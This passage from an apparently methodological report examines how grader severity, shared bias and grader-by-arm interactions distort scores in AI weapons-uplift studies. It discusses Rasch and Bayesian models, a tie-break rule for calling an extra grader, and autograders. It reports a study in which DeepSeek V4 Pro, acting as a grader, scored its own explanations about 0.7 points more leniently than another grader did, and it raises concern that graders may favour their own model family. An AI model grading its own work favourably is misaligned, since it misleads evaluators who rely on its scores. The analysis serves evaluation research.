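A cybersecurity study shows how far these measures can diverge. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four models explain attacks on websites. Two experts scored 192 of the explanations from 0 to 5 on three qualities.

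| Quality | Same score | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about the attack's intent | 98.4% | 99.5% | 0.796 |
| Sensitivity to context | 82.3% | 99.5% | 0.406 |
| Completeness of reasoning | 52.1% | 99.5% | 0.235 |

The near-perfect agreement across the middle column overstates how closely the experts agreed. Their average total score was 4.8 out of 5, and when nearly all scores are 4 or 5, almost any two are within a point of each other. The published figures imply that the experts' completeness scores differed by about 0.48 points on average. Randomly shuffling one expert's scores among the answers would have given an average difference of about 0.63, so the experts' scores for the same answer were only about a quarter closer than chance would produce.

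Kappa can be low even when graders are careful. If every answer is about equally good, there are few real differences for graders to agree on. Weapons plans pose the same problem because most amateur plans score badly. Organisers should therefore publish the spread of the scores along with kappa or alpha.

Sun and colleagues also had three other specialists prepare reference scores. The specialists' kappas for the models' understanding of intent ranged from 0.22 to 0.41 at first, and rose to between 0.93 and 0.97 after they agreed on clearer standards and discussed their differences. The researchers did not count the final figures as evidence of reliability and relied instead on a separate check by a fourth expert.

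### Why agreement can't rule out a shared bias

A bias that all the graders share can raise their measured agreement. Suppose a model gives participants no real help, and the true quality of plans and each grader's noise both have a standard deviation of one point. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between plans, is then 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.50.

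Now suppose both graders add a point to every plan from the model arm, which contains half the plans. This creates a false uplift as large as Amazon's threshold for a material gain. It also adds 0.25 to the variance between plans, so the correlation rises to 1.25 ÷ 2.25, or 0.56. The graders therefore look more reliable because they share the same bias.

Low agreement can mislead too, because agreement statistics do not distinguish random noise from systematic bias, as Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Skewed Score*. In their simulated example, alpha was below zero because human graders consistently gave higher scores than automated ones. Alpha rose substantially when the researchers removed each grader's average tendency. Such a difference in severity would have little effect on a comparison between arms if every grader read plans from both.

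### Separating severity from quality

The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, estimates severity directly. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives this equation:

**log(Pₙᵢⱼₖ ÷ Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎) = θₙ − δᵢ − λⱼ − τₖ**

In that paper, n stands for a person taking a test. In a weapons evaluation it would stand for a plan.

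| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pₙᵢⱼₖ | Probability that grader j gives plan n a score of k on rubric item i |
| Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎ | Probability that the same grader gives it the next lower score |
| θₙ (theta) | Quality of plan n |
| δᵢ (delta) | Difficulty of item i, or how hard it is to score well on it |
| λⱼ (lambda) | Severity of grader j |
| τₖ (tau) | Difficulty of getting from a score of k − 1 to a score of k |

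If a plan has a quality of 1 and the item and step difficulties are both zero, the right-hand side is 1.5 for a lenient grader with a severity of −0.5, so the higher score is about 4.5 times as likely as the lower one. For a harsh grader with a severity of 0.5, the higher score is only about 1.6 times as likely. An analyst fits the equation to all the scores at once and gets an estimate of each plan's quality that accounts for how severe its graders were.

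A harsh grader can take a full point off a middling weapons plan but can hardly lower one already close to zero. The Rasch equation allows for this because it works with odds instead of subtracting a fixed number of points for each grader.

Item difficulty is less useful for detecting bias, but it shows which rubric items help separate good plans from bad ones. An item that nearly every plan passes, or nearly every plan fails, can't do this. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, applied item response theory, the family of models that includes the Rasch model, to questions used to test AI models and found that many were no longer informative.

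Analysts also have to check whether the model fits. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which applies the equation to human and AI ratings of summaries, compares the equation's predictions with the actual ratings and confirms that both sets of raters used all five scores. A weapons study could easily fail the second check. No plan in RAND's study reached 7 on the 9-point scale, so its scores can't be used to estimate how hard it is to get from 7 to 8.

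Three features of the equation limit what it can reveal about bias:

- Severity has no natural zero. Analysts usually set the panel's average severity to zero, so a panel that is too harsh as a whole looks normal.
- Each grader has a single severity for the whole project. To detect drift, an analyst has to estimate it separately for earlier and later plans.
- A grader is equally severe towards both arms. If all the graders favour the model arm, the equation counts the bonus as higher quality.

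### Why graders must overlap

Suppose one grader reads plans 1 to 20 and gives them an average score of 4, and another reads plans 21 to 40 and gives them an average of 5. The second grader may be more lenient, or the second set of plans may be better. If both also read the same ten plans and the second grader scores those a point higher, leniency becomes the more likely explanation.

An analyst can compare two graders who scored none of the same plans if other graders link them. For example, if one grader scores some of the same plans as a colleague, and that colleague scores some of the same plans as a third grader, the analyst can compare all three. If the panel splits into groups with no plans in common, the analyst can compare the groups only by assuming that their plans were equally good.

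Random assignment usually creates enough links between graders. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sorts answers into random batches, gives each answer a set number of graders and never sends a grader the same answer twice. The software divided 942 answers among 15 experts. If each answer had three graders and any expert could receive any answer, each pair of experts would share about 27 answers.

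Amazon's design would produce much less direct overlap. The chemical part of the study had 12 technical experts and about 182 plans, with two technical readings of each plan. If the organisers assigned plans at random, each pair of experts would share only about three. But each expert would still have about 30 plans in common with colleagues, enough for a rough estimate of that expert's severity.

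Some sets of scores have no overlap between graders, so an analyst can't separate a grader's severity from the quality of the work that grader received. For a RAND report on automated grading, three biologists scored one set of answers together, but each record in another set was graded by only one of three biologists. In Anthropic's chemical red teaming, each of three experts rated only the scenario that he or she had developed.

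### The grader-by-arm interaction

Dubois and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute propose a more flexible model, a Bayesian regression. It starts with loose assumptions about the size of each effect, then uses the scores to narrow the range of plausible sizes. Like the Rasch model, it does not assume that the step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 9 to 10.

The researchers built the model mainly to compare human graders with autograders. It estimates an average for each type of grader and how far each individual grader departs from it. If a grader has given few scores, the model pulls its estimate for that grader towards the average for the type, so two or three odd marks don't make the grader look extreme. The model can also estimate a separate effect of answer length for each grader.

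In an uplift study, comparing how much each grader's scores rise with length is more useful than correcting all scores for length, which could remove real uplift. If one grader's scores rise much faster with length than a colleague's for the same plans, at least one of them is giving length the wrong weight.

For an uplift study, the most important addition is an interaction between grader and arm. Dubois and colleagues use a similar term to test whether an autograder favours answers from its own model family. With study arms in place of models, the equation becomes:

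**underlying score = average + plan + grader + arm + (grader × arm) + length**

The grader term is the grader's severity. The interaction is the extra amount that a particular grader adds to or subtracts from one arm's scores. In the invented example below, two graders read the same plans.

| Grader | Mean without model | Mean with model | Gap between arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
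| B | 4.0 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| Average | 4.75 | 5.55 | 0.8 |

Grader B scores both arms more harshly than A. B's gap between the arms is also 0.6 points larger than A's, which is the interaction. If the true uplift is 0.5, A is even-handed and B favours the model arm. An analyst who leaves out the interaction would report an uplift of 0.8 and treat the difference between the graders' gaps as noise.

The interaction shows only that the graders differ in how they score the two arms. The same table is also consistent with a true uplift of 1.1, in which case B is right and A penalises plans written with the model, or with no uplift at all, in which case both graders favour those plans.

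When graders A and B disagree, control responses can show which of them is right. If B scores a chatbot-style version of a plan 0.6 points higher than a plain version with the same content, and A scores both the same, B is responding to style. If neither grader responds to style, B may have noticed something in the science that A missed.

Detecting an interaction between grader and arm takes many plans. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of one point and two graders both read 20 plans from each arm, the margin of error for the difference between their gaps in scores across arms is about ±0.9 points. Each grader would need to read about 87 plans from each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 points. Amazon's experts read around 40 plans each, so an analyst could learn little about any one expert.

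Groups of graders are more practical to compare than individual graders. Suppose a study has 350 plans in each arm, and each plan has one grader who often writes with chatbots and one who doesn't. Organisers could measure the gap between the arms' average scores for each group of graders. The difference between the two groups' gaps would have a margin of error of about ±0.2 points. Organisers could make the same comparison between graders who doubted AI's usefulness beforehand and those who worried about it.

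Failing to find an interaction is weak evidence of fairness when the estimate has a wide margin of error. Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing in advance a range of effects too small to matter, and concluding that graders are equivalent only if every plausible value of the effect falls inside it. Their examples all use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but provide no evidence about how real graders of weapons evaluations behave.

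The cybersecurity study contains a real example, although its graders were models. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored explanations by four models, including itself, and GPT-5.6 Luna then scored the same explanations.

| Model that wrote the explanations | DeepSeek's average score | Luna's average score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.66 | 3.96 | 0.70 |
| GLM 5.2 | 4.57 | 4.01 | 0.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.65 | 4.13 | 0.52 |
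| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.75 | 4.25 | 0.50 |

DeepSeek was about half a point more lenient than Luna towards the other three models, and 0.7 points more lenient towards itself. The extra 0.17 points moved it from last place in Luna's ranking to second in its own. Sun and colleagues conclude that they had not fully eliminated the risk of self-preference. But Luna might instead have graded DeepSeek unfairly, and the two sets of scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

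### Amazon's rule for calling another grader

The table shows how often two scores would differ by at least 3 points if each grader's noise had a standard deviation of one point before rounding to a whole number. Gupta and colleagues called in an extra grader when the gap was that large.

| Invented case | Model-arm plans with an extra grader | Internet-only plans with an extra grader | False uplift in the first two scores |
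|---|---|---|---|
| Neither grader is biased | 8% | 8% | 0 |
| One grader is a point harsher on everything | 16% | 16% | 0 |
| One grader adds a point to model-arm plans | 16% | 8% | 0.5 |
| Both graders add a point to model-arm plans | 8% | 8% | 1.0 |

The rule adds the most graders when one grader is harsher on everything, which does not distort the comparison. It adds no more graders when both share a bias, which distorts the comparison most, than when neither is biased. An extra grader helps when someone has misread a step in a plan or missed a fatal flaw, but a third grader with the same bias would not correct the other two.

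As an easy check based on the third row, organisers could publish how often the rule applied in each arm. A clear difference would be a reason to look for graders who treat the arms differently, although graders may also disagree more about one arm because its plans are harder to judge.

The rule has a different weakness when graders estimate likelihoods. It requires a gap of at least 30 percentage points, so it misses large disagreements about small probabilities. If one grader puts the chance of mass casualties from a biological plan at 1% and another puts it at 25%, no extra grader reads the plan, even though the first estimate is well below Amazon's 4% threshold and the second is about six times the threshold. Estimates of 45% and 75% do trigger the rule, though both are far above the threshold.

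Comparing odds would avoid this problem. The odds differ by a factor of about 33 in the first case and less than 4 in the second. Organisers could also bring in another grader whenever two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, because those disagreements are the most likely to affect the decision.

### Automated graders as a cross-check

An autograder can score every plan again at little cost, and it doesn't get tired. A 2025 RAND report by Persaud and colleagues found preliminary signs that their autograder matched human experts. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), by a second RAND team, used the same biology questions and three other sets of tasks to compare five ways of instructing an autograder.

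The simplest method, a single prompt containing the whole rubric, generally worked best. With GPT-4.1, its scores for the 48 biology answers differed from the experts' average by 12% of the 0-to-10 scale. Research assistants with little training in biology were off by 19%, but the autograder's advantage over them was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences between individual graders. Having the model judge each rubric item separately did not consistently improve the results. All the autograders used models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

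A study could detect a one-point uplift despite an average grading error of 1.2 points, because averaging scores over hundreds of plans would shrink the error unless it favours one arm of the study. The RAND biology test couldn't show whether grading errors favour one arm, because a single model, Mistral-7B, wrote all 48 answers.

It also couldn't reveal errors in the experts' own scores. Dev and colleagues caution that human graders make mistakes, but they had to use the experts' scores as the right answers. If those biologists overrated fluent writing, an autograder that did the same would appear more accurate than one that didn't.

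This is a serious limitation for an autograder that a company has tuned to match its experts. Suppose the true uplift is 0.5 points and the experts give a 0.4-point bonus to polished plans, nearly all of which come from the model arm. The experts would report an uplift of about 0.9. An autograder that had learned their bonus and added 0.2 points for length would give about 1.1. The company might then mistake the autograder's result for independent confirmation of its experts' result.

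The autograder that OpenAI tuned to one trusted biosecurity expert carries both risks. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the grader was OpenAI's own o1-preview, and it scored answers from OpenAI's models and from competing models such as Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. If o1-preview scored OpenAI's models too generously, gpt-oss would have looked more dangerous compared with the models already available, which would have made OpenAI more cautious about releasing it. The same bias in a competitor's grader could make OpenAI's models look less capable than they are.

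Language models can also use a rating scale differently from people. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted Rasch models to nine language models' ratings of hate speech. The language models differed systematically from human raters in severity and in how they used the scale, and question order affected them differently. An analyst should therefore treat an autograder as one more grader, with its own severity and interaction with the study arm, and not as a standard.

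An autograder may be most useful for detecting drift in the experts' grading. Dev and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1 graded all 48 biology answers in 16 seconds for about 16 cents. Organisers could run one fixed version of an autograder over every plan after the experts finish. If the experts scored plans half a point higher than the autograder in the first week and half a point lower in the last, their standard has probably moved, even if the autograder's own standard is wrong. This comparison is safer if the experts read the plans in random order, because the plans in the two weeks should then be of similar quality.

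Organisers could look for errors in individual scores by sending new experts the plans on which the autograder and the original experts differ most. They should mix in a random sample of plans on which the two agree, because the two will agree wherever the autograder has learned the experts' errors.
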